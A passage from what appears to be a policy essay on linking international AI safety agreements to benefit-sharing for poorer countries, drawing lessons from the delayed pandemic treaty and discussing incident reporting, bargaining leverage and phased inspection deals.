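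Poorer states might change this by negotiating together. Suppose 40 of them do, and a frontier state fears that unsafe developers would move to any of the 40 that had no rules. If it expected to lose 200 without the group's cooperation, and the chance of a substitute were only 0.2, it would pay up to 160, or 4 for each country instead of 0.6. That could pay for modest shared computing centres. But if 39 countries had already signed, the last could demand far more than its share, so the group would need to agree how to divide the money before anyone signed.

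Under this model, a poor country negotiating alone will probably not gain much from bargaining. The main reasons to help such a country with infrastructure are fairness and development, as they are for a poor country with no virus to trade.

### Should AI safety wait for a deal on benefits?

The pandemic talks are a warning about delay. Governments decided to negotiate a treaty in December 2021, according to Health Policy Watch's *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement Is A Global Public Good* (2026), and five years later it is still not open for signature. Think Global Health's *Why Pandemic Agreement Negotiations Failed* describes an earlier failure, when disputes between richer and poorer countries held up most of the provisions left to review.

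Governments would have less time for such a dispute over AI. Five years is fifteen times the current lag between leading models and open-weight ones. If AI talks took that long, people could download a dangerous model years before governments agreed on how to control it.

The delay has not clearly helped poorer countries either. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) judged that negotiators had severely diluted the treaty's commitment to equity. GHF's *A Little Fairer is Not Good Enough* says that concrete examples of fair outcomes are hard to find after more than thirty years of access and benefit-sharing in international law.

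But demands for benefits were not the only cause of delay. Third World Resurgence argues that the talks nearly collapsed because developed countries insisted that technology transfer be voluntary. If so, removing the link between samples and vaccines might not have produced a quick treaty, since the two sides would still have disagreed about technology transfer.

The main argument for linking AI safety to benefits is that a safety accord needs members. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the strongest argument for involving more states is that an effective regime must be global, as with pandemic preparedness. Malicious users can move or hide their location. A government that would take on only duties, without benefits, might not join, and developers or smugglers could then use its territory.

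The strength of this argument depends on the safety measure. Testing the most advanced models mainly requires cooperation from a few companies and the states that host them. It would be hard to justify delaying those tests while nearly 200 governments negotiated over computing centres. Stopping chip smuggling or preventing unsafe developers from moving abroad requires cooperation from many more countries, some of which would take on burdens for little direct gain. Benefits may be necessary to persuade them.

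Incident warnings should probably be shared without asking for anything in return. They take little effort to send and can protect the sender as well as others. Services Australia did not learn of the flaw in its portal until a month after OpenAI had recorded it, and negotiating payment would have lengthened that delay. The PIP Framework similarly exempts samples shared only for non-commercial public health work.

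People who report incidents may need protection from punishment more than they need payment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes an Indian incident database that separates reporting from penalties. The Australian review also suggested exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents or near misses. South Africa would have benefited from such protection when it reported Omicron, although in that case other governments imposed the punishment.

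Some benefits need not wait for a safety agreement. Dennis and colleagues suggest that those who want to promote development could start funding basic digital infrastructure immediately, because it is promising and carries little risk. This would leave frontier states with less to offer later, but it might make their promises easier to believe.

Governments could agree on a framework for the harder measures first and negotiate the details separately. Scholefield and colleagues cite Maas and Villalobos, who advise listing the follow-up agreements at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. Poorer countries would still risk losing their bargaining power once they had accepted the safety duties. In the pathogen talks, South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) proposes that countries' duties begin only when a minimum number of manufacturers has joined.

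An AI agreement could instead start inspections immediately and end them after three years unless the promised benefits had arrived. Frontier states would get early information, and host countries would keep some leverage. But three years may be too short to build a computing centre, and by then a host that relied on foreign models might be afraid to let the agreement end.
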